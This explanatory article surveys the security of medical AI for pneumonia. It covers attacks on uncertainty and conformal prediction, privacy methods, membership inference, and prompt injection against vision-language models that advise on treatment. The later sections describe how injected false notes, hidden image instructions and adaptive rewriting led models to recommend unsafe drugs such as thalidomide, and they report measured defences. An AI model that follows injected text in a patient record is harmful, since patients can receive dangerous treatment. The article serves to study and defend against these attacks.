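Ledda and colleagues (2023) describe a doctor who uses uncertainty to decide which tumour outlines need closer attention, and an attacker who burdens the doctor with needless checks. They did not test this attack. A clinic that receives too many referrals might lower its confidence limit from 90% to 80%. The system would then accept the one-shade attack in the table, in which the model gives the wrong answer with 87% confidence.

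An attacker would need access to many images to flood a clinic with uncertain cases, and ransomware would probably cause more disruption. Raising uncertainty about a single patient is easier and could delay treatment, but a doctor would still review the case, so a confident wrong answer is more dangerous for that patient.

Some systems also choose which expert receives a case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks that send cases to a less accurate expert, or to the attacker's associate, who earns more as a result. Someone might try the second kind of attack if a hospital paid outside radiologists for each X-ray they read. Referral protects the patient only if the case reaches a competent clinician who has time for it.

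### Why conformal guarantees fail, and how to repair them

Conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't depend on the model, which makes it seem safer, but it does depend on exchangeability. An attacker breaks exchangeability by choosing the change to the input for its effect on the score, so the new score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores.

In the three-class example, the imaginary patient's set contained bacterial and viral pneumonia. If an attacker lowers the probability of bacterial pneumonia from 60% to 5% and raises that of viral pneumonia by the same amount, the set contains only viral pneumonia. A set with one class looks certain, so the system doesn't refer the patient. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) cites evidence that training the model on attacked images doesn't by itself restore the promised coverage.

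Robust conformal prediction extends the coverage guarantee to every change to the input up to a stated size. As *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) explains, the system calculates a provable limit on how far an attacker could have moved each class's score. It then includes every class that could have been in the set before the attack. If the set for the original X-ray would have contained the right class, the set for the altered one must contain it too, so coverage stays at 90% or above.

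Robust sets are larger. In the linear model, a one-shade attack can move the score by 3.94 in either direction. If the set includes every class with a probability of at least 20%, the robust version has to include both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" whenever the score is between −5.3 and +5.3, so the system would refer every patient whose probability of pneumonia was between 0.5% and 99.5%.

Better methods can reduce this drawback. Early versions used randomised smoothing and tended to produce large sets. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) instead used software that calculates how far a network's outputs can move. It exceeded its target coverage in every test, with smaller sets than the best earlier methods. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of the image instead of many, but its guarantee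 is an average over the random noise, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, also attack the images used to set the limit. When that attack had a suitable strength, coverage stayed close to its target over a range of attack sizes, and adversarial training made the prediction sets smaller. This method is simpler than calculating a provable limit for each image, but the developer has to anticipate roughly how strong the attack will be.

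Even a robust guarantee of 90% allows the prediction set to miss the right class for one patient in ten. It also assumes that the mix of patients is the same as when the developer set the limit. An attacker who can choose which patients to target could look for those the method already gets wrong.

### Does adversarial training also protect the estimate?

Some evidence suggests that adversarial training makes a model's uncertainty estimates, as well as its answers, harder for an attacker to change. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, measured how far an attacker could raise or lower the entropy of predictions from 23 adversarially trained models. They concluded that adversarial training protects against both kinds of attack without a special defence.

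Their theory covers two classes and unlimited training data. If the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can move the model's probability by β, the best trained model gives that class a probability of

z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this is 0.82. The model starts less confident, so an attacker must raise its confidence more to produce a confident answer. It is also harder to push across the boundary, where uncertainty is highest. But a system with a 90% limit would now refer this patient even without an attack.

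*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, July 2026) compared six adversarial training methods on small photographs. Several improved accuracy under attack but made uncertainty estimates worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. To keep the risk of error at 5% under attack, models trained with three strong methods could answer for only 18% to 26% of images.

The two findings are compatible, because the 2024 paper measured how far an attacker can change the uncertainty estimate, and Sournac and colleagues measured whether the estimate is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. An attacker may be able to change the estimate only slightly, but doesn't need to change it if the model is already confident in its mistakes. Sournac and colleagues' measure matters more for referral.

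Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training. The network returns an amount of evidence for each class instead of a single set of probabilities. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. In the three-class example, evidence of 1, 7 and 1 becomes 2, 8 and 2, so bacterial pneumonia has a probability of 8/12, or 67%. Evidence of 19, 79 and 19 gives the same 67%, but the larger total indicates more support for it. During training, the software looks for the change to each image that most distorts the evidence and adjusts the parameters to reduce the distortion.

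The new method's accuracy, averaged over unaltered and attacked photographs, was 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best older method. The share of cases in which the system accepted a wrong answer, averaged over all referral rates, fell from 7.7% to 6.5%. On attacked images alone, one older method was sometimes slightly more accurate, but the new method was better at assigning high uncertainty to its errors.

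That improvement is modest and was measured on photographs of everyday objects. Pal and colleagues describe research on attacks against chest X-ray models as still fairly limited. Of the groups behind these attacks on uncertainty, only Yao's used medical images. The main tests of evidential training also used attacks designed to change the answer, whereas an adaptive attacker would look for an answer that is both wrong and confident, as Feng's group did against Bayesian networks.

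## Privacy techniques and their effect on attacks

A model trained on patients' X-rays can reveal whose X-rays they were. Privacy techniques are mainly meant to prevent this, so they protect the people in the training data, not the patient being diagnosed. A pneumonia model that reveals nothing about its training records can still misclassify a bacterial infection as viral when someone alters the image. But privacy techniques also change how a model learns and who can see its parameters, and both affect how easily an attacker can fool it.

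### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training X-rays that differ by a single image, and let M be the training procedure, which is partly random. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, a smaller ε puts a tighter limit on how much the results of training can differ with and without one patient's record. δ is a small allowance for failure of that limit, usually less than 1 divided by the number of records. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding a patient's X-ray can make any outcome of training at most 2.72 times as likely. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the patient was included can never become more than 73% sure by studying the model. With ε = 10, the maximum is 99.995%, which guarantees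 almost no privacy, though real attackers may end up much less certain.

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters using the average gradient of a batch of images. The standard private version works as follows:

1. The software calculates a separate gradient for each image.
2. It clips each gradient, which means shortening any that is longer than a chosen bound C to length C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation sC.
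4. It divides the total by the number of images, B, and moves the parameters by that amount times a step size λ, the learning rate.

In symbols, with θ for the parameters and g for the gradients,

new θ = θ − (λ/B) × [clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B) + noise of size sC]

Suppose C = 1, s = 1.3 and the batch has 256 X-rays. No single X-ray can move the total by more than 1, and the noise typically moves it by 1.3 in any given direction, so the noise hides whether that X-ray was in the batch. A pattern common to all 256 can move the total by as much as 256, far more than the noise does, so the model can still learn it. Each training step reveals a little more about the X-rays, so ε grows during training.

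### PriMIA: training across hospitals and diagnosing in secret

Differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals, but someone still has to collect the X-rays in one place. Federated learning avoids this. A central server sends the model to several hospitals, each hospital trains it on its own X-rays, and the server averages the resulting models and sends the averaged model back for another round.

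The hospitals' updates can leak information, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct images from gradients. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates by secret sharing. If one of a hospital's numbers is 7, its software might split it into −12, 5 and 14 and give each partner one piece. A single piece looks random. Each partner then adds up the pieces it holds and publishes the total, and these totals add up to the sum of the hospitals' numbers.

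*Privacy-preserving medical image analysis* (Ziller, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2020) presents PriMIA, an open-source framework that combines these methods. The researchers trained a network to classify children's chest X-rays as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia, with the training images divided among three computers. On 145 new X-rays, the federated model with secure aggregation was right 88% of the time. The same network trained in one place was right 90% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

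Two radiologists each scored 79% on the same images, but one scored 47% on bacterial pneumonia and 88% on viral, while the other scored 84% on bacterial and 41% on viral. A clinician would therefore have weak grounds for overruling the model's choice between bacterial and viral pneumonia from the X-ray alone.

PriMIA also offers encrypted inference. The hospital splits the new patient's X-ray into secret pieces, the model's owner does the same with the model's parameters, and computers calculate the diagnosis from the pieces. Only the hospital can read the result. This keeps the patient's X-ray private but does not protect the accuracy of the diagnosis.

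Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation directly on encrypted data, can be very slow. *privateST*, a system that uses it to predict gene activity from microscope images, took about 12 minutes and up to 432 gigabytes of memory to process one image of 64 by 64 pixels. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has about 12 times as many pixels.

Ziller and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from their models and recovered nothing usable. The attack did worst against the model trained with secure aggregation. This is encouraging, but Cresswell (2025) points out in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that a failed privacy attack doesn't prove a system is safe, since a stronger one might succeed.

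### Finding out who was in the training data

Models tend to be slightly more confident about images they were trained on than about new ones. Membership inference exploits this difference. The attacker obtains a patient's record, asks the model for a prediction, and compares the model's confidence with that of similar models.

Researchers used to report how well such attacks worked on average. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, June 2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues instead measured the risk to each patient. They used seven datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs, heart recordings and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so about 100 models were trained with any given record and about 100 without it. They calculated an area under the curve for each record, which is the chance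 that a model trained with the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. A patient's score was the highest among their records, because identifying one record is enough to identify the patient.

On average the attacks did little better than guessing, but for a few patients they were almost always right. These patients are easy to miss because they barely change the average. If one patient in a thousand has an area under the ROC curve of 1 and all the others have 0.5, the average is 0.5005.

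The exposed patients tend to have unusual records, which a model has to memorise to some extent because it has few similar ones to learn from. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole mammography set, although the models predicted only breast density. In the emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, appeared among the most exposed more than twice as often as expected.

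More powerful models exposed more patients. On the skin photographs, the share of patients with an area of at least 0.95 rose from none with the smallest network to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and finally 1 in 10. These figures are rough because the set doesn't record which images belong to the same person and has only 16,523 images, so 1 in 10,000 is one or two of them. The last and largest increase came from giving the same type of network larger images, 128 pixels across instead of 64, not from adding layers. Chest X-rays showed a similar trend at a lower level. Hospital models usually read larger images than these, so the trend is concerning. It is also another argument for the small networks that Rodriguez and colleagues found harder to fool.

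To show that outsiders could carry out such an attack, Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models, using a third public model for comparison. The areas under the curve were 0.61 and 0.65. But the X-rays from inside and outside each training set came from different hospitals, so the attack may have worked partly by telling hospitals apart. A real attacker could also use that difference, though it reveals less about any one patient.

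The harm from membership inference depends on the dataset. Learning that someone's record was in a dataset of cancer patients reveals a diagnosis, while learning that their X-ray helped to train a general pneumonia model reveals little more than that they once had a chest X-ray. *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a statement from the Technical University of Munich, gives the hypothetical case of a former cancer patient whose insurer learns of the illness this way and raises the premium. The attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the patient's record and comparable models, and anyone who has the record may already know most of what the attack would reveal.

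An audit can also miss patients who are at risk. Wang, Baracaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, found large disparities between attacks, and even between runs of the same method. Knolle and colleagues used one family of attacks, so methods they didn't try may expose other patients.

### What protection costs

Federated learning doesn't help against membership inference, because the attack works on the finished model. Differential privacy does help, and in the *Nature* audit, smaller values of ε lowered the risk for everyone. At ε = 1, however, some patients were more exposed than the guarantee seemed to allow, because it covered single records and these patients had contributed several. Someone with ten X-rays, each protected at ε = 1, has a personal guarantee of only ε = 10. Knolle and colleagues recommend calculating ε for each patient rather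 than for each record.

Differential privacy reduces a model's accuracy. In *The role of self-supervised pretraining in differentially private medical image analysis*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise pneumonia and four other labels in five collections of chest X-rays. The table gives the average area under the curve for networks trained without privacy and for private networks, with ε below 1, that were pretrained on either another set of chest X-rays or everyday photographs.

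| Collection | No privacy | Private, started from chest X-rays | Private, started from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| PadChest | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| CheXpert | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| UKA-CXR | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

With a good starting point, the loss is 0.03 to 0.06, which a hospital might accept. But that starting point was a network trained without privacy protection on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the patients in MIMIC-CXR, which is one of the seven collections that Knolle and colleagues found vulnerable.

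### Does private training make a model easier to fool?

Differential privacy limits how much changing a training record can affect a model, but not how much changing the pixels of a new X-ray can affect its output. Only experiments or further theory can therefore show how private training affects robustness to such changes, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions.

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with and without differential privacy. On unaltered digits, the ordinary network was right 99.1% of the time and the private one 96.5%. When an attack using projected gradient descent could change each pixel by up to 0.1, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 80% and the private one's to 61%. The private network was also far more sensitive to changes that were not optimised to cause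 errors. It classified 28% of brightened images correctly, compared with 97% for the ordinary network. Similar sensitivity in a diagnostic model could matter when a technician adjusts the settings of a scan.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, repeated the comparison with two networks and a wider range of attacks. Some private models had seemed to resist projected gradient descent, but an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeded against them, so their apparent robustness came from gradient masking. The table shows how often the gradient-free attack succeeded with changes of length 1.

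| Training | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| Private, C = 1, s = 1.3 | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| Private, C = 10, s = 1.3 | 57.2% | 86.9% |
| Private, C = 10, s = 3 | 91.5% | 93.6% |

With tight clipping (C = 1), the private models were only somewhat easier to fool than the ordinary ones, and they did slightly better against changes of length 2. With loose clipping and more noise, the private models had almost no resistance.

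Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that badly chosen settings, rather than privacy itself, cause the damage to robustness. They trained image classifiers on small photographs at ε = 2 with a range of learning rates, then attacked them by changing each pixel by up to 2/255.

| Training | Learning rate chosen for | Unaltered | Under attack |
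|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Accuracy | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Private | Robustness | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary | Accuracy | 94.6% | 55.9% |
| Ordinary | Robustness | 94.3% | 79.6% |

All the private models have the same privacy guarantee, but their accuracy under attack ranges from 27% to 81%. Most developers tune for accuracy without an attack, which would lead them to pick the model that is least accurate under attack.

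These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest, partly because of how private training adds noise. Each step adds noise of size λsC/B to the parameters, where λ is the learning rate, s the noise multiplier, C the clipping threshold and B the batch size. The privacy guarantee, ε, depends on the number of steps, the share of the data in each batch and s, but not on λ or C. Raising C from 1 to 10 at the same learning rate thus adds ten times as much noise without changing ε. Robustness collapsed when Boenisch and colleagues increased the noise by loosening the clipping, and when Bu and Zhang increased it by raising the learning rate.

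The theories are compatible because each concentrates on a different part of the procedure. Bu and Zhang study clipping in a linear model with two classes, one more varied than the other. In ordinary training, the harder class produces larger gradients and pulls the boundary to the most accurate position. Clipping gives the classes equal pull, which can leave the boundary in a more robust position. Their explanation leaves out the noise, which Xu and Chen (2026) study in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*. The noise accumulates in the parameters and makes them larger, so an attack moves the network's scores further, just as it did with larger weights in the linear pneumonia model.

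Xu and Chen prove that an upper limit on the loss under attack rises with the noise. A higher limit allows more damage but doesn't prove that more occurs, so their theorem doesn't contradict the robust private models. They also found that pretraining on public images helps less when those images differ from the private ones. On photographs, a large network's accuracy after private training fell from 91% to 43% when they rotated the private images by 45 degrees. Chest X-ray models pretrained on everyday photographs also performed poorly, which fits this pattern.

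Bu and Zhang are probably right that privacy needn't ruin robustness, but their private model was still somewhat less accurate. At a middle learning rate, it scored 91.8% on unaltered images and 78.9% under attack, compared with 94.3% and 79.6% for the most robust ordinary model. These four studies used digits, small photographs and other standard test images, but no X-rays. To settle the matter for pneumonia, someone would have to compare private and ordinary X-ray models over the full range of learning rates and clipping bounds, using gradient-free attacks as well.

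### How robustness can expose training data

Adversarial training can make membership inference easier. Cresswell cites Song and colleagues, who tested six common defences against adversarial examples and found that all six raised the success rate of membership inference. Training on altered versions of an image gives that image more influence over the model, so the model's confidence on it may differ more from its confidence on new images.

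Developers can add differential privacy to counter this, but it is hard to combine with adversarial training. Private training is already slow because it needs a separate gradient for every image, and adversarial training adds altered copies that take many steps to calculate. All the copies of one patient's X-ray draw on that patient's data, so the developer must count them together when calculating ε.

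Cresswell also cites Boenisch and colleagues for the opposite effect and says that the success rate of membership inference rose from 19% to 95%. In the original paper, those figures are for adversarial examples. The 95% comes from a model chosen to demonstrate gradient masking, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect of private training.

### What partners can see and what encryption hides

Federated learning gives the model's parameters to every participating hospital. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) concludes that this increases the need for defences against white-box attacks, since any malicious partner can see the parameters. An insider at one hospital could design altered X-rays using its copy of the model, then use them against another hospital running the same model.

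In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) simulated an attack by one of three hospitals training a shared model. They used brain scans and microscope images of lymph nodes. The attacker followed the rules during training and saw only its own patients' data, but received the shared model in each round. Tailoring the attack to the type of image made it significantly more successful. The researchers also warn that hospitals in such a network usually standardise their images, which makes their data more alike and helps attacks transfer.

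*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) proposes using hardware to shield the model in a protected area of the partner's computer, so that the partner can't read the gradients it needs to design an attack. The partner could still train a substitute model on its own X-rays and design an attack against that, which might also work on the shielded model.

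With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates from all hospitals, so it can't easily check whether one hospital has sent a poisoned update.

Encrypted inference hides the model's parameters from the hospitals that use the model, so an attacker there has only black-box access. It also hides the X-rays from the model's owner, who would have to run any detector or filter on encrypted data, which takes more computation, and couldn't have a person examine a suspicious image. This is a minor problem if the hospital is honest and checks its own images before encrypting them, but a serious one if a clinic wants to defraud an insurer, because the encryption would hide the evidence from the model's owner.

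### Combining privacy, robustness and uncertainty

Private training also conflicts with uncertainty estimation. According to Cresswell, clipping during private training makes models less well calibrated, which leads to larger conformal prediction sets and so to more referrals.

Calibration images also need protection, because the limit in conformal prediction is one patient's score, and private training of the network does not hide it. The developer can add noise to the limit, but must then enlarge the sets to keep the promised coverage. An outsider can also learn more from the sets than from a single answer, and Cresswell cites experiments in which the sets made membership inference more successful.

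Adversarial training tends to enlarge prediction sets even for unaltered images. If a developer adds all three protections to the three-class model, clipping and adversarial training may therefore each enlarge the sets.

Cresswell deliberately looked for harmful interactions and left out helpful ones, so the paper shows that conflicts are common but not how large they are or whether careful design can avoid them. For every pair of the five properties covered, which also include fairness and explainability, Cresswell found at least one harmful interaction in each direction. There is little evidence on combinations of more than two properties. Cresswell names three works that consider such combinations, and none of them covers privacy, robustness and uncertainty together. A hospital that wants all three would have to measure each of them again whenever it changed one, using attacks designed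 for the complete system.

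## Language models that advise on treatment

The protections described so far are designed for classifiers, which leave the treatment to a separate rule. A vision-language model, which accepts images and text and replies in text, can both diagnose and recommend treatment. A clinic could give it a patient's X-ray, doctor's notes and blood results, and it would reply with a diagnosis, a drug and a dose.

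Systems built on language models have become good at diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study of MAI-DxO, which questions simulated patients and orders tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, and 80.3% of 325 emergency cases, compared with 46.8%.

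An attacker who fully controls the three-class model can only make it recommend antibiotics, supportive care or a search for another cause, whereas one who controls a language model can make it recommend any drug at any dose. Free text also makes some of the earlier protections harder to apply, including randomised smoothing and conformal prediction, which need a fixed list of possible answers. A developer could make the model choose from a list of approved treatments, but this would remove some of the flexibility that makes these models attractive.

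### Prompt injection

A language model processes its whole input as one sequence. The developer's instructions, the patient's question, the doctor's notes and any documents the system has looked up become word fragments in that sequence, and an image encoder turns any X-ray into lists of numbers that join it. Developers train models to give the developer's instructions priority, but this is only a learned tendency, and a model can still follow instructions that appear elsewhere in the sequence.

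*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as an attack in which someone supplies input that the model treats as instructions rather than data. The input can be in the user's own message (direct injection) or in something else the system reads, such as a web page or an earlier note (indirect injection).

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, use a broader definition that includes text without instructions. In one of their examples, a newborn exposed to HIV needs the drug zidovudine, but a false note attributed to expert consensus is enough to make a system offer reassurance instead. The broader definition suits medicine because real records contain many opinions and recommendations from other people, and a false one can look just like the rest.

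Jailbreaking is different because the user tries to get past the model's safeguards. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) pressed seven models from early 2025 to write medical disinformation, and every model did so in at least 70% of cases. The user had asked for false text, so this is evidence of weak safeguards rather than of a way to mislead someone else's doctor. Still, more than 820 hospitals in China had deployed DeepSeek by May 2025.

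Prompt injection is also easier for an attacker than changing pixels, which usually requires calculating the effect of the changes on the target model or a substitute. Injected text works through its meaning, so an attacker can write it without knowing the model's parameters. It has no equivalent of the perturbation limit η, since one short sentence can reverse the advice. An image can carry both kinds of attack. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) note in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that attackers can hide instructions in images and metadata. Instructions written in an image count as prompt injection, even though they consist of pixels, because the model reads them as language.

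### Altered X-rays

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, tested whether pixel changes can mislead a vision-language model that reads chest X-rays. Their target was GPT-4.1, which newer OpenAI models have since replaced. They calculated the changes on a public image encoder, without querying GPT-4.1, and relied on the attack transferring to it. GPT-4.1 had to classify 100 X-rays, 25 from each class, as normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia or lung opacity. It misdiagnosed 61% of the altered images.

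That figure is hard to interpret. The case study counts every wrong diagnosis as a successful attack but gives no error rate for the unaltered X-rays, and random guessing among four equal classes would be wrong 75% of the time. The classes also overlap, since COVID-19 pneumonia is viral and "lung opacity" covers any abnormal shadow.

In one example from the study, GPT-4.1 correctly reported lung opacity on the original image. On the altered version, it diagnosed COVID-19 with high confidence and described patches typical of the disease, a description Zhang and colleagues call fabricated. A classifier would have returned only the wrong label, but the language model also supplied written evidence for it, which could make the error harder for a doctor to catch.

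### The Korean study

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) measures how often injected text leads to unsafe advice. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, each a six-turn conversation between a patient and a model. In the attacked version, software added text to the patient's message at the third turn, when the patient asked for treatment. Some of the added text drew on the patient's details, and some cited invented research or guidelines.

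The researchers ran each scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without the attack, for a total of 216 conversations. The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with an attack (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without one.

| Model | Unsafe recommendation | Still present at the sixth turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
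| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reported that the effect persisted in over 80% of cases for all three models. The research paper's figures support this for only two of them, and the overall rate was 69.4%. Unsafe opioid advice persisted in 18 of 36 attacked conversations, but this figure needs care because 10 of 36 conversations without an attack also ended in mildly inappropriate opioid advice.

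The 94.4% success rate also combines attacks that could cause very different harms. In 45 of the attacked conversations, the attack was meant to make the model recommend red ginseng, and it succeeded every time. Some of those patients had cancer or were bleeding, but others had diabetes or high blood pressure, and for them the main danger is a delay in proper treatment. The other 63 conversations involved opioids, a toxic drug combination or drugs that harm a fetus. The attack succeeded in 57 of them, so excluding ginseng lowers the success rate only slightly, to 90%.

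A further test used the leading models of October 2025 in one scenario, in which a pregnant patient asks for treatment for nausea and an attacker tries to make the model recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. In the simulated attack, malicious code on the user's device altered the message before it reached the model. The attack succeeded in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These results show that the larger models could fail, but five runs per model are too few to show how often, since an attack that works half the time would still succeed in all five runs about once in 32 such sets.

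Developers have since replaced all six models. *KlinikeBench* (September 2026), a test of clinical ability, already includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Tests of newer models

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of models from the first half of 2026. It adds one false sentence, supporting a wrong option, to each of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. Across 11 model configurations, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models switched to a wrong answer on 51.5% of the questions they had answered correctly without the false sentence.

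Better medical knowledge didn't guarantee resistance to the attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.4 on the original questions (83.5% against 81.3%), but the false sentence overturned 65.0% of its correct answers, compared with 36.1% for GPT-5.4. Letting the models reason for longer made GPT-5.4 a little more resistant and Gemini a little less.

The apparent source of the sentence mattered more. Claims presented as a guideline or clinical document succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 18.5% for claims presented as the patient's own belief. A false entry in the medical record may therefore do more damage than a false statement by the patient.

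Clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 of the answers. They judged that 34 were wrong in a way that could cause serious harm and another 41 were wrong with low or moderate potential for harm. At least 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, far more than in the full test, so the reviewers probably saw an unusually bad sample. The share of wrong answers that could have caused serious harm, 34 of 75 or 45%, is therefore more useful than the error rate in this sample.

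In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) also graded harm from 0 to 4, and compared attacks placed in the user's question with attacks placed in retrieved documents. Failures caused by documents were more often of moderate severity than those caused by the question. They also found that a defence can reduce successful attacks without reducing severe harm to the same extent, so a developer who counts only successful attacks may choose the wrong defence. Their absolute rates are less reliable because another language model did the grading, 27% of that model's replies were unusable, and the main results count those replies as unsafe. The 13 models they tested were also older.

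### From a scripted case to a real consultation

In all these tests, the false text has already reached the model. The risk in practice depends on two further steps:

risk = P(text reaches the model) × P(model follows it) × P(nobody stops the advice)

The risk to patients depends on how often attackers reach a consultation, how often the model follows them, and how often someone catches the bad advice. The tests measure only the second. If, for illustration, attackers reached one consultation in 100,000, the model followed them 94.4% of the time, and someone caught half of the bad advice, about five consultations in a million would end with a patient receiving it. No study has measured how often attackers reach consultations with medical chatbots, so nobody can say whether the true figure is higher or lower.

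A script also determines what the patient says, whereas a real patient might mention the pregnancy again, ask a pharmacist, or ignore the advice. The Korean study had no clinician in the conversation. Patients usually need a prescriber and a pharmacist to get thalidomide, so at least two people could stop the error. Red ginseng seems the least dangerous of the recommendations, but it is the easiest to follow because patients can buy it without anyone's approval.

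Surrounding information can also weaken an attack. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models a true sentence for the right option alongside false ones for all the others, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell from 51.5% to 18.7%. A real record usually contains some correct evidence, but it may not address the attacker's claim as directly.

Scripted tests can also understate the danger, because the attacker in them normally writes the text once and never sees the reply. Sakib and colleagues let an attacker see each answer and rewrite the text up to five times. Depending on the method, these attacks succeeded in 54% to 84% of cases, against systems where fixed attacks had an average success rate below 30%.

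### Defences with a measured effect

The simplest defence is to warn the model that added medical information may be false. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, this lowered attack success by only 10 to 14 percentage points. Web search helped more. On especially hard questions, it reduced attack success against Gemini 3.1 Pro from 81.5% to 16.1%, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still failed 40.7% of the time.

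Some medical systems have several language models discuss a case before deciding, which might be expected to expose a false claim. Sakib and colleagues found that it doesn't do so consistently. All the models read the same record, so the false text can mislead most of them at once. Their alternative relies on a useful discovery. When a model had followed a false note, they asked the same model separately whether the patient's findings supported the note, and it rejected the note 84% to 89% of the time. Their defence builds on this check:

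1. One model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a test result, or a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A second model looks for judgments that support the system's answer. If there are none, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the second model checks every judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge.
4. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system decides again.

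The table shows how often each of eight kinds of injected text changed a correct answer on a medical exam question to the answer the attacker chose. MDAgents and MedAgents are systems in which several models can discuss a case, and Qwen and Llama are the language models they run on.

| System | No defence | Best older defence | Checking judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
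| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Accuracy without an attack changed by less than a percentage point, and the checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records. But the adaptive attacker who rewrites the text still succeeded in 27% to 35% of attacks. That is an improvement on 54% to 84%, but it is several times the rate in the table. An attacker with access to the defence's own models might succeed more often.

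The defence can also delete true notes that the checking model can't confirm. A correct expert note in the record raised one system's accuracy from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence on. Deletions are most likely on the hardest questions, where a specialist's opinion is most valuable.

The defence has a more basic limit with X-rays, because it assumes that the findings are true. If an attacker alters the image and the model reports signs of viral pneumonia, the defence checks everything else against that report. A genuine note by a doctor who suspected a bacterial infection might then fail the check. A hospital would need to protect the image separately.

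### Services that renew prescriptions

In December 2025, the company Doctronic began a pilot in Utah in which a language model renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state officials waived rules that would have prevented the pilot. According to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026), patients choose from drugs they have already received and answer clinical questions, and the system sends approved renewals to a pharmacy.

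Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system handles that class by itself and passes uncertain cases to a physician. It would then be a closed loop for the cases it does not pass on. Doctronic told regulators that its treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but that is little evidence of how the system would perform when someone is trying to deceive it.

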